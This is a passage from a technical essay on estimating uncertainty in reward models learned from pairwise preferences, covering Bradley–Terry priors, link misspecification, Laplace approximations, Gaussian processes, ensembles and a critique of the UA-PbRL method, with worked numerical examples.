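where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Taking the logarithm and differentiating at z = 0 gives the mean, ψ(a) − ψ(b), and differentiating again gives the variance, ψ′(a) + ψ′(b). Here ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of log Γ, and ψ′ is its own derivative.

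| Record | a and b | MAP reward | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 3 wins in 4 | 4 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 30 wins in 40 | 31 and 11 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.36 |

One win in one comparison and three wins in four give the same MAP reward, log 2, but the posterior is wider after the single win. Its middle 95% runs from −1.67 to 4.36, compared with −0.93 to 2.89 after three wins in four. The prior keeps the MAP estimate finite, but the estimate still includes no measure of uncertainty.

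The posterior mean is higher for the trajectory with less evidence because the density has a long tail towards high rewards. A training procedure that used mean reward to compare the trajectories would therefore rank the one with a single win higher.

The MAP estimate also depends on whether the posterior is written in terms of φ or r. In terms of φ, the posterior after one win is Beta(2, 1), whose density is highest at φ = 1, which corresponds to an infinite reward. In terms of r, the same posterior peaks at log 2, which corresponds to φ = 2/3. The prior and data are the same in both cases, but the density of r includes the factor σ(r)σ(−r), which moves the peak.

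*Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) shows the same effect with a coin. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) constructs, for any chosen answer, a change of variables that makes it the MAP estimate whatever the data. The posterior mean also depends on the choice of variable. After one win, the mean of φ is 0.667, but the mean reward of 1 corresponds to φ = 0.731. The medians do agree, since the median reward is 0.88, the median of φ is 0.707, and σ(0.88) = 0.707. Probabilities also stay the same, so the trajectory has a 75% chance of being above average on either scale. However, the median is hard to generalise to several unknowns, as *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) points out, and a dataset of trajectories has thousands.

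### Other priors

Statisticians have proposed several other priors for the Bradley–Terry model. Whelan compared them by four criteria: the prior should treat all competitors alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, be proper (have a total probability of 1), and stay the same for existing competitors when others join.

| Prior | All alike | Wins and losses symmetric | Proper | Unaffected by newcomers |
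|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on rewards | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Jeffreys' rule for the whole network | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Davidson and Solomon's family | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dirichlet on exp(r) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Independent Gaussian on rewards | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent logistic on rewards | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Davidson and Solomon (1973) proposed a conjugate prior for the whole network. Whelan's symmetric version adds fictitious wins and losses between every pair of real competitors, so updating means adding the real results to these counts. The posterior is still hard to use because neither its normalising constant nor the distribution of a single reward has a simple formula. The number of fictitious comparisons per trajectory also grows with the dataset. With one win and one loss per pair, each trajectory has two fictitious comparisons in a dataset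 of two trajectories and 1,998 in a dataset of 1,000. In a typical preference dataset, the fictitious comparisons would far outweigh the real answers.

Caron and Doucet put independent gamma priors on the strengths exp(r), mainly because this makes sampling easy. They treat each comparison as a race in which each competitor's arrival time is exponentially distributed with a rate equal to its strength, and the earlier arrival wins. This gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the winning times were known, the gamma priors would be conjugate, and each strength would have its own gamma posterior. Their algorithm alternates between drawing winning times given the strengths and drawing strengths given the times. Over many rounds, the draws represent the joint posterior, including its width and correlations.

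Dividing independent gamma strengths by their sum gives a Dirichlet distribution, so this prior has the same asymmetry between wins and losses that Whelan found in the Dirichlet prior. For example, when the gamma distribution has shape 1, a reward has a 3.4% chance of lying more than 3 below its median but less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 3 above it. The prior therefore makes very bad trajectories far more likely than very good ones, and nothing about preferences gives a reason to expect that.

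Independent Gaussian priors and the logistic priors that come from Beta(α, α) meet all four criteria. The next table shows the MAP rewards for a trajectory that has beaten only average opponents. The Gaussian prior has a standard deviation of 1.81, the same as the Beta(1, 1) prior.

| Straight wins | No prior | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(½, ½) | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
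| 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 3.04 | 2.50 |
| 100 | infinite | 4.62 | 5.30 | 4.32 |

The Gaussian prior shrinks extreme rewards more because its tails are thinner, but the differences are modest. The prior's width matters more here than its shape.

More importantly, Gaussian priors can include correlations. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022) uses a prior covariance between local areas, and a sampler much like Caron and Doucet's that keeps each step in closed form. Whelan's criteria rule out any prior knowledge that distinguishes between competitors, because it would be unfair in a sports ranking. Trajectories don't need to be treated fairly, and it's sensible to expect two nearly identical recordings to have similar rewards. A shared term for each policy's recordings would also widen the posterior for the gap between the operator and the random agent,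 which was far too narrow under the independent priors.

### The probit link

The main alternative to the sigmoid is the probit link, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. This link gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which a person perceives each item's quality with normally distributed noise and picks the item that seems better. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two links usually produce very similar fitted models, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the estimates as nearly identical.

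The sigmoid and probit links differ mostly on pairs where people rarely make mistakes. The probit link Φ(x/1.7) stays within about 0.01 of the sigmoid σ(x) everywhere, but at a reward gap of 5, the sigmoid predicts that the worse trajectory wins about once in 150 comparisons, and the probit link about once in 600. At a gap of 8, the rates are about one in 3,000 and one in 800,000. A single careless answer on an easy pair therefore distorts the inferred rewards more under the probit link.

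*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that with a probit link and a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior is skew normal. This provides a usable conjugate family for comparisons that share rewards, but it requires replacing the sigmoid link with the probit. It is also computationally demanding, because calculating the probability of the data involves a normal distribution with as many dimensions as there are comparisons. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that ordinary Gaussian approximations are inaccurate here because they are symmetric and cannot capture the posterior's skew.

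### When the link or the noise scale is wrong

If the assumed link is wrong, more data narrows the posterior without moving it to the true rewards. Suppose people choose the better of two trajectories 95% of the time, however large the reward gap, because they occasionally press the wrong key. If trajectory A is far better than B, and B is far better than C, the win rate is 95% for all three pairs. Under the sigmoid link, a 95% win rate corresponds to a gap of 2.94. But if A and B differ by this much, and so do B and C, then the gap between A and C is 5.89, which predicts a win rate of 99.7% instead of the actual 95%.

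With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit is a reward gap of 2.31 for both A–B and B–C. This predicts win rates of 91% for these pairs and 99% for A–C, and all three predictions are wrong. The posterior still narrows around these values as comparisons accumulate, so its width can't be used to detect the error. Checking predicted win rates against observed ones would reveal it, but only if people have judged the same or similar pairs many times.

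The compromise also depends on how often each pair is compared and on the fitting method, neither of which would matter if the link were right. If most of the comparisons were between A and C, the gap for A–B would fall towards 1.47. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores as the closest least-squares fit to the log-odds of each pair, which remains well defined when the model is wrong. In this example it gives 1.96.

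The error can even reverse a conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs preferences over four responses in two groups. One group has the higher average log-odds, largely because one of its responses is preferred to one other response 98% of the time, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but its numbers are contrived and reversals may be rare in practice.

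*Sign-SZPO* (2025) ran simulations in which the true link was linear, and the performance of most algorithms that assumed a logistic link dropped significantly. The paper proposes an algorithm that does not need to know the link, so the test conditions suited its purpose. The algorithms also learned online rather than offline.

One response is to learn the link from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the rewards and fitting a link of any shape that never decreases and treats the two sides symmetrically. This improved predictions for football, baseball and tennis results. But the fitting problem may then have several local optima, and reward differences lose their fixed scale, so a gap of 1 no longer implies a 73% preference as it does under the sigmoid.

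The noise scale can be wrong even if the link has the right shape. Researchers often write the choice probability as σ(k(r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ))), where k is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that the posterior becomes more concentrated as the assumed k rises, and that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with k.

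For example, let the candidates for r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ) be −1, 0 and +1 again, with equal priors. Suppose the true difference is −1 and the true k is 1, so people wrongly choose τᵢ 27% of the time. The table shows the posterior probability of −1 for three assumed values of k.

| Assumed k | After one mistaken answer | After 100 answers, 27 of them mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.179 | above 0.999 |
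| 5 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

With k = 5, a single mistake almost rules out the true difference. After 100 answers, the posterior is practically certain that the difference is 0, because a real difference would produce hardly any mistakes under k = 5. With k = 0.2, the posterior is less confident than it should be but still favors the true difference. If the difference could take any value and the prior were flat, assuming k = 5 would only shrink the estimated rewards by a factor of five. The wrong conclusion comes from combining the wrong k with a non-flat prior or a limit on the size of the rewards.

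Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds, where they could calculate the posterior exactly over 1,000 candidate reward functions. Assuming too little noise hurt the learned reward much more than assuming too much, so they recommend erring towards a low k. Better still, they suggest estimating k by asking people to make choices according to a reward function that the researcher already knows. In offline learning, this is possible only if whoever collected the data also collected such choices. The comparisons alone cannot separate k from the size of the rewards, because doubling k and halving every reward gives the same predictions. Any estimate of k from them therefore depends on the prior.

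## Approximate posteriors for reward models with many parameters

A separate reward for each trajectory gives no information about trajectories that nobody has compared. A reward model computes all rewards with shared parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, so the posterior is a distribution over θ:

p(θ given the data) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser)).

Here p(θ) is the prior, r_θ(τ) is the reward of trajectory τ under θ, and the product has one factor per comparison. Each θ assigns a reward to every trajectory, so the posterior over θ also gives a distribution over the rewards of trajectories that were never compared.

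The constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one is hard to compute when a reward model has many parameters. In the earlier example with three candidate rewards, it was a sum of three products, but trying ten values for each of 64 parameters would require summing 10⁶⁴ products. Practical methods avoid this sum by drawing samples from the posterior or by approximating the posterior with a simpler distribution.

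### Sampling the weights of a linear reward

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, r_θ(τ) = θ·x(τ), where x(τ) lists the trajectory's features, each summed over its steps, and θ holds their weights. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned such weights for simulated driving. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use the same sigmoid likelihood, a uniform prior over the allowed weights, and four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding another car. Sadigh and colleagues use a log-concave distribution, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, so it cannot have several separate peaks.

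Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a posterior by taking a random walk through the possible values of θ. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used it to learn rewards for Atari video games. Their algorithm, Bayesian REX, works as follows:

1. Start from a random θ, scaled to length 1.
2. Propose a new θ by adding a small Gaussian random number to each weight and rescaling to length 1.
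3. Divide the proposal's prior times likelihood by that of the current θ.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to the proposal. Otherwise, record the current θ again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the data are a single comparison. The current θ puts the winner ahead by 1, for a likelihood of 0.731, and the proposal makes the two trajectories equal, for a likelihood of 0.5. With equal priors, the ratio of the proposal's posterior to the current one is 0.68, so the walk moves to the proposal 68% of the time. It would always accept a proposal that put the winner ahead by 2. The posterior's normalizing constant cancels in the ratio, so nobody has to calculate it. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

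Each game had 12 demonstrations and all 66 pairwise preferences among them, based on the true scores. A neural network turned each game state into 64 features, and Brown and colleagues froze this network before sampling. This let them sum each demonstration's features once, so evaluating a proposal took only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. If each proposal had changed the whole network, they would have had to run all the demonstrations through it again every time.

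The samples also give a distribution over a policy's total reward. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out had the highest posterior mean reward of five policies, 102.5, although its true score was 0. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, while the other four policies all had positive 5th percentiles. In Breakout, however, a policy with a true score of 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, compared with 1 for a policy that did nothing. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the preferences contained hardly any evidence about such good play. A wide posterior is a sign of unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad. Adding one ranked recording of each policy corrected the order, but this is impossible with a closed dataset.

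The posterior captures uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. If two trajectories have the same feature totals, every sample gives them the same reward, so the posterior assigns probability 1 to their being equally good, even if nobody has compared them. This matters for hand-written features, where Katz and colleagues found that adding one feature learned by a neural network improved predictions of held-out answers for 14 of 15 participants, by 2% to 21%.

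Bayesian REX learns its features partly from the same 66 preferences that the sampler later uses, so those preferences count twice. Brown and colleagues warn that features trained only on so few preferences may overfit, and they add other training tasks, such as predicting the next state. They also fix the length of θ at 1, which sets the noise scale in advance and limits the sampler to exploring the direction of θ.

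### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian distribution centred on the MAP estimate. The width comes from the curvature of the log posterior at its peak. If the peak is sharp, nearby values of θ fit much worse, so the Gaussian is narrow. For a linear reward whose weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1/λ, *RewardUQ* gives the curvature as the Hessian matrix

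H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ.

The sum has one term per comparison. Δ is the winner's features minus the loser's, p = σ(θ·Δ) is the winner's predicted probability at the MAP estimate, ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of products of all pairs of entries in Δ, and I is the identity matrix. The covariance matrix of the weights is H⁻¹, so the variance of the reward difference between any two trajectories with feature difference Δ is ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. A feature that never differed within a compared pair adds nothing to the sum, so its weight keeps the prior variance.

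The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. It is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0099 for a pair with a 99% favourite, so one even pair narrows the posterior about as much as 25 lopsided ones. Small changes in θ barely alter the prediction for a lopsided pair, so its answer does little to distinguish between neighbouring values of θ. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the same expression, p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, as the Fisher information about the weights.

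The factors change whenever θ does, so a system that keeps collecting answers has to recompute the whole sum each time. *RewardUQ* drops the factors, as an earlier active-learning method did, to avoid this recomputation. To see what is lost, suppose the model has a single weight with prior variance 1, and Δ = 1 in all 100 comparisons.

| Wins in 100 | MAP estimate | Standard deviation with the factors | Standard deviation without them |
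|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Without the factors, the posterior has the same width in both cases and is too narrow in each. Doubling all standard deviations would correct the 50–50 record but leave the unanimous one far too narrow. Offline learning does not need the shortcut, because one pass over the fixed dataset is enough to compute the full sum.

Even with the factors, the approximation is poor when there are few comparisons. In the earlier example of one win in one comparison, its 95% interval is −1.71 to 3.09, while the exact posterior's is −1.67 to 4.36. The approximation misses the exact posterior's long tail towards high rewards. After 30 wins in 40 comparisons, the standard deviations are almost the same, 0.35 for the approximation and 0.36 for the exact posterior.

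H has a row and a column for each parameter, so for a language model with 70 million parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore trains the model in the ordinary way, then applies the approximation only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters. This takes little computation, but like Bayesian REX with its frozen features, it treats everything below the last layer as known.

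### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on the reward function. Under this prior, the rewards of any set of trajectories have a joint Gaussian distribution, with correlations that depend on how similar the trajectories are. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) starts from the covariance exp(−c‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the features of two trajectories and c is a constant. With c = 1, the correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. A comparison therefore narrows the posterior for similar trajectories and leaves distant ones almost unchanged, so the uncertainty about a trajectory's reward depends on how many similar trajectories people have judged.

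Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary point x̄. They do this by subtracting exp(−c‖x − x̄‖² − c‖x′ − x̄‖²) from the covariance, which makes the variance at x̄ zero. This affects the prior but not which preferences the model can represent. The reward gap between two distant trajectories has a prior variance of about 2, or only 1 if one of them is at x̄.

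With N comparisons, the update involves 2N rewards, one for each side of each comparison. Bıyık and colleagues use the probit link and a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable values of these rewards and estimates their covariance. The matrices have 2N rows and columns, and the computing time grows with the cube of N, so ten times as many comparisons take about 1,000 times as long. When Cercola and colleagues ran a Gaussian process on a ten-dimensional test problem, the computer ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. Somebody also has to design a short list of features for the method. The posterior leaves out uncertainty about those features, and if c is too small, it will be overconfident about trajectories unlike any that people have judged.

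A Gaussian process allows the reward to have any smooth shape. Bıyık and colleagues had ten people teach a robot to hit a golf ball towards targets that each person valued differently. The features were the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed or angle, so it cannot favour a target in the middle. After 15 questions chosen by the algorithm, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out answers and the linear model 62%. With 15 random questions, the Gaussian process also predicted only 62%. These figures are rough because there were only five held-out questions per person, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from choosing the questions, which is impossible with a closed dataset.

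### Averaging the predicted preference

All of these methods give a distribution for the reward difference D between two trajectories, τᵢ and τⱼ. The probability that a person prefers τᵢ to τⱼ is the average of σ(D) over this distribution. Suppose D has a Gaussian posterior with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. At the mean, the probability is σ(2) = 0.881, but the average over the posterior is 0.775. The average is lower because values of D above 2 can raise the probability by at most 0.119, while values below 2 can reduce it much more, to 0.5 at D = 0 and 0.119 at D = −2. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 without changing the mean, the average would rise to 0.871.

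Under the probit link, Bıyık and colleagues give an exact formula for the average, Φ(m/√(2s² + v)), where m and v are the mean and variance of D and s is the noise in how people perceive each trajectory. A larger v brings the fraction closer to zero and the prediction closer to one half. For the sigmoid link, a common approximation is σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)), which gives 0.777 in the example.

With a Gaussian posterior, averaging never changes which trajectory is predicted to win, so it can improve calibration but not accuracy. The averaged probability also does not show why it is close to one half, since a difference known to be exactly 1.24 also gives 0.775. *RewardUQ* points out that random variation in the reward itself would flatten the sigmoid in the same way, and more data would not remove it.

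### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random initial weights. The mean of their rewards is the estimate, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. Shin and colleagues treated the members as approximate samples from the posterior and found that different random seeds were enough to make them diverse. Ensembles work with any network and let all its layers vary, but they require training several models, often five.

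Shin and colleagues measure doubt about a pair in two ways. Disagreement is q(1 − q), where q is the share of members that give τᵢ a probability above 0.5 of being preferred. With five members, it can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24. Information gain is the entropy (unpredictability, in bits) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If two members predict 0.9 and 0.1, disagreement is 0.25 and information gain is 0.53 bits. If they predict 0.51 and 0.49, disagreement is still 0.25, but information gain is almost zero because both predictions are close to 0.5.

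We have to centre the members' rewards before comparing them, because each member adds its own arbitrary constant. If one member gives trajectories A and B rewards of 3 and 2, and another gives them 103 and 102, their predictions are identical, but the standard deviation of A's reward across the two members is 71. Subtracting each member's average reward over the same set of trajectories removes the constants, and the standard deviation falls to 0.

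*RewardUQ* centres rewards by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This is reasonable for language models, where people compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards doesn't affect the comparisons. In a single pool of trajectories, the penalty would distort the rewards, because two excellent trajectories should both be above average, but the penalty pulls the sum of their rewards towards zero.

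The Laplace approximation has a similar problem. A feature with the same value in every trajectory cancels out of every comparison, so its weight keeps the prior variance and makes each individual reward look uncertain. The feature also cancels out of the difference between two rewards, so it adds nothing to the variance of that difference. *RewardUQ* bounds a preference by taking the highest plausible reward for one response and the lowest for the other, which ignores this cancellation and can make the bounds too wide.

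### Ensemble spread and the number of comparisons

A more basic objection to ensembles is that their spread has no established relation to the number of comparisons. Cercola and colleagues call ensemble disagreement a rough measure of uncertainty, but for linear rewards it can be zero however little data there is. The posterior for a linear reward with a Gaussian prior has only one peak, so all members that train to convergence reach the same θ, whether there are four comparisons or 10,000. Neural networks have many good solutions, so their members differ, by an amount that depends on the starting weights and the length of training. Once every member ranks all the training pairs correctly, further training tends to increase the rewards, and therefore their spread, without any new evidence.

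One reply is that a different training procedure can connect the spread to the evidence. *RewardUQ* penalises each ensemble member for moving away from its own random starting weights, so the members stay apart where the comparisons provide no evidence and move together where they provide a lot of it. However, its loss averages over all comparisons and gives the penalty a fixed weight. Repeating every comparison 100 times would therefore change neither the loss nor the spread among the members that minimise it. For the penalty to act like a prior, its weight would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

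Even with a shrinking penalty, the members agree too closely, because they all fit the same random errors in the answers. Training each member on its own bootstrap resample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, corrects this. The table shows the standard deviation for a single weight with prior variance 1 when people split evenly and Δ = 1 in every comparison. The calculation treats the log-likelihood as quadratic, draws the starting weights from the prior, and sets the fixed penalty equal to the shrinking one at four comparisons.

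| Comparisons | Posterior | Different starts only | Fixed penalty | Penalty shrinking as 1/n | Shrinking penalty and resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

So an ensemble can approximate a posterior, but only if its training is set up for this. The match in the last column also depends on a linear reward and on mixed answers. Resampling 100 identical answers always returns the same record, and a deep network has no such simple formula. The practical alternative is to check calibration on held-out comparisons. This shows whether the spread is about right for typical pairs, but rare segments, where the uncertainty matters most, hardly affect the result.

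Offline methods rely on the approximate posterior having an accurate spread. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises rewards by an ensemble's uncertainty when training a policy. It shows that the penalised value is a lower bound on the policy's true value if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

### Dropout

Dropout requires training only one network. It switches off random units during training and at prediction time, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different reward. Shin and colleagues apply it to the last layer and use the rewards from several passes per prediction as posterior samples.

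The spread again has only a loose connection to the evidence. Suppose dropout switches off each feature xⱼ of a linear last layer with probability q and scales up the others to keep the mean unchanged. The variance of the reward is then

q/(1 − q) × Σ θⱼ²xⱼ².

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula, so it affects the result only by changing the fitted weights. If a feature had the same value in both trajectories of every compared pair, a penalty on large weights will push its weight towards zero. Dropout then shows almost no uncertainty about that feature, whereas the Laplace approximation gives it the full prior variance. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) also cites earlier studies in which dropout approximated posteriors poorly.

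### Inference in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik propose a posterior that covers all layers of a network but lets the weights vary in only a limited number of directions. They write the parameters as θ = θ₀ + Az, where θ₀ is a trained set of weights, z is a list of 200 numbers, and A is a fixed matrix that maps z to changes in all the weights. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 weights. To construct A, they train the network on a small initial set of comparisons, record the weights during training, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights varied most. Random directions are an alternative.

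The prior on z is Gaussian, and an extended Kalman filter updates it after each comparison. The filter approximates the predicted probability as a linear function of z around the current mean. It treats the answer, coded 1 or 0, as this prediction plus Gaussian noise with a preset variance. These two simplifications keep the posterior Gaussian.

For example, suppose the only unknown is the reward difference D, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted probability is 0.5, its slope is 0.25, and the noise variance is 0.25. If the person chooses τᵢ, the answer is 0.5 higher than predicted. The filter multiplies this error by 0.25/(0.25² + 0.25) = 0.8, so the mean rises to 0.4. The variance falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. The exact posterior has mean 0.41 and variance 0.83, so the approximation is close here.

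Each update uses only the newest comparison. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, this made the method about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as MCMC on the last layer. The other methods retrained on all earlier comparisons after each new one, which is unnecessary with a fixed dataset, so the advantage is probably smaller offline. Unlike in exact Bayesian updating, the order of the comparisons affects the result, because the filter makes each linear approximation around its current mean.

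The posterior has no uncertainty outside the 200 directions, and directions taken from training may miss the most uncertain ones. Training mainly moves weights that affect the comparisons. If a feature never varied within the compared pairs, its weight may hardly move, and A may then contain no direction for it, so the method treats the weight as known. Random directions avoid this bias, and in one test task they matched or beat the directions from training once there were enough of them. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so Zhou and Biyik recommend the method mainly for learning a single person's preferences. They leave open whether the method works for reward models the size of large language models.

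## Beta distributions predicted by a neural network

A network can also output the two parameters of a Beta distribution, α and β, directly, without a posterior over its weights. This takes only one network and one pass per prediction. Xu and colleagues do this for trajectories in UA-PbRL (uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning), and Hong and colleagues do it for pairs of language-model responses in ICRM (variational in-context reward modeling). The training objective determines whether α and β still work as counts of wins and losses, and in both methods they mostly do not.

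### How UA-PbRL trains its networks

UA-PbRL starts with a Beta network, a transformer that reads a trajectory and outputs α and β for its win probability φ. Once this network has converged, a reward network reads the same trajectories and outputs a mean mₜ and a standard deviation sₜ for the reward at each step t. Its training repeats four operations for every trajectory:

1. Draw a reward for each step from a Gaussian distribution with mean mₜ and standard deviation sₜ.
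2. Add up the step rewards, with discounting, to get a trajectory reward r⁰.
3. Apply Newman's iteration K times, starting from r⁰, to get an updated reward rᴷ.
4. Adjust the reward network to reduce (rᴷ − r⁰)².

A policy then trains on rewards drawn from the reward network, with an objective (CVaR) that concentrates on the worst outcomes.

The Beta network's α and β replace the one fictitious win and one fictitious loss in Newman's iteration. If a trajectory has wⱼ wins and lⱼ losses against trajectory j, each update is

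new r = r + log(W / L), where

W = α σ(−r) + Σⱼ wⱼ σ(rⱼ − r),

L = β σ(r) + Σⱼ lⱼ σ(r − rⱼ).

Xu and colleagues write the update equivalently in terms of exp(r), and their algebra is correct, since the posterior density peaks where W = L for every trajectory. However, their convergence proof updates one trajectory at a time, while the printed formula uses the previous round's rewards throughout and so updates all trajectories simultaneously. Simultaneous updates can converge very slowly. If A has won 300 of 400 comparisons with B, and α = β = 1 for both, each round reverses the sign of the error in the reward gap and reduces its size by only about half a percent.

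### The objective for α and β

The Beta network learns by variational inference, which looks for the member of a simple family that comes closest to the posterior. For a trajectory with w wins and l losses, the quantity to maximise is

w E[log φ] + l E[log(1 − φ)] − λ KL,

where E averages over Beta(α, β), and KL is the KL divergence of Beta(α, β) from the prior, Beta(1, 1). The first two terms favour distributions that make the recorded answers probable, and the last is a penalty for leaving the prior. The maximum is at Beta(1 + w/λ, 1 + l/λ). With λ = 1 this is the ordinary rule of adding wins to α and losses to β.

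The objective that Xu and colleagues print for individual trajectories scores each loss with −log φ instead of log(1 − φ). If we read it as a sum over a trajectory's w wins and l losses, it becomes (w − l) E[log φ] − KL, so a win and a loss cancel. Its maximum, if it has one, is at Beta(1 + w − l, 1).

| Wins and losses | Bernoulli likelihood | Printed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(2, 1) |
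| 3 and 1 | Beta(4, 2) | Beta(3, 1) |
| 30 and 10 | Beta(31, 11) | Beta(21, 1) |
| 500 and 500 | Beta(501, 501) | Beta(1, 1) |
| 1 and 3 | Beta(2, 4) | no maximum |

The printed objective does not distinguish a trajectory with 500 wins and 500 losses from one that nobody has judged. A trajectory with more losses than wins has no best Beta distribution, because −log φ grows without limit as φ approaches 0 and outgrows the penalty. Reading the terms as averages does not help, because they then cancel for every trajectory that has both won and lost.

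This may well be a misprint. Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a general objective that contains the log-likelihood of the data, and the log-likelihood of a lost comparison is log(1 − φ). Their released code would show which version they ran. The rest of this discussion uses the correct likelihood.

Even so, two difficulties remain. The first is the penalty's weight, λ. The printed objective does not include it, but the Beta network's settings list a "regularizer weight" of 0.1. If that is λ, each answer counts ten times, so three wins in four comparisons give Beta(31, 11), the correct posterior for 30 wins in 40.

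The more serious difficulty concerns what happens when segments are similar but not identical. Xu and colleagues expect a network to recognise where people have compared similar trajectories more often. Suppose a dataset has 100 segments so alike that the network gives them the same α and β. People have judged each one once, and 75 of them won. The objective then contains 100 answers, but it also contains 100 penalties, one for each segment. The two grow together, and the best Beta is

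Beta(1 + 0.75/λ, 1 + 0.25/λ).

When λ = 1, this is Beta(1.75, 1.25), so κ = 3. A single segment judged once also gets κ = 3, whereas pooling the 100 answers would give Beta(76, 26), with κ = 102. The network can use similar segments to improve the mean, but its concentration reflects the number of comparisons per segment, not the total across similar segments.

In gridworlds this matters little, because identical segments occur often and their comparisons add up. In the continuous maze of Xu and colleagues, the 100-step segments come from 30 recorded trajectories per policy, each up to 600 steps long, so exact repeats are probably rare. If every segment appears once, the best κ is the same everywhere, including both the crowded safe corridor and the sparse risky region, a problem that a Gaussian process does not have.

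### Using the same comparisons twice

UA-PbRL trains the Beta network on the comparisons, uses its output as the prior, and then multiplies that prior by the likelihood of the same comparisons. Bayesian updating calls for data not already used to form the prior. The reuse is explicit in the notation of Xu and colleagues, who write the prior as p₀(φ|D), the belief about φ given the dataset D.

The effect is easy to calculate when α and β come from counts and all opponents have a known reward of 0. After w wins and l losses, the prior already includes 1 + w wins and 1 + l losses, and the likelihood adds w and l again.

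| Record | MAP reward, data used once | Standard deviation | MAP reward, data used twice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 3 wins in 4 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 30 wins in 40 | 1.04 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.26 |

In this case, using the data twice gives defensible MAP rewards but makes the posteriors too narrow. Three wins in four give a MAP reward of log(7/3), or 0.85. In general, (1 + 2w)/(1 + 2l) equals (½ + w)/(½ + l), so the MAP reward is the same as with Jeffreys' prior and the data used once. But the standard deviation after three wins in four is 0.74, while a correct update from Jeffreys' prior gives 1.12. With many comparisons, using the data twice shrinks the standard deviation to about 71% of its correct value, as if twice as many people had answered. With a KL weight of 0.1, each answer would count eleven times, ten in the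 prior and one in the likelihood, and the standard deviation after three wins in four would be only 0.34.

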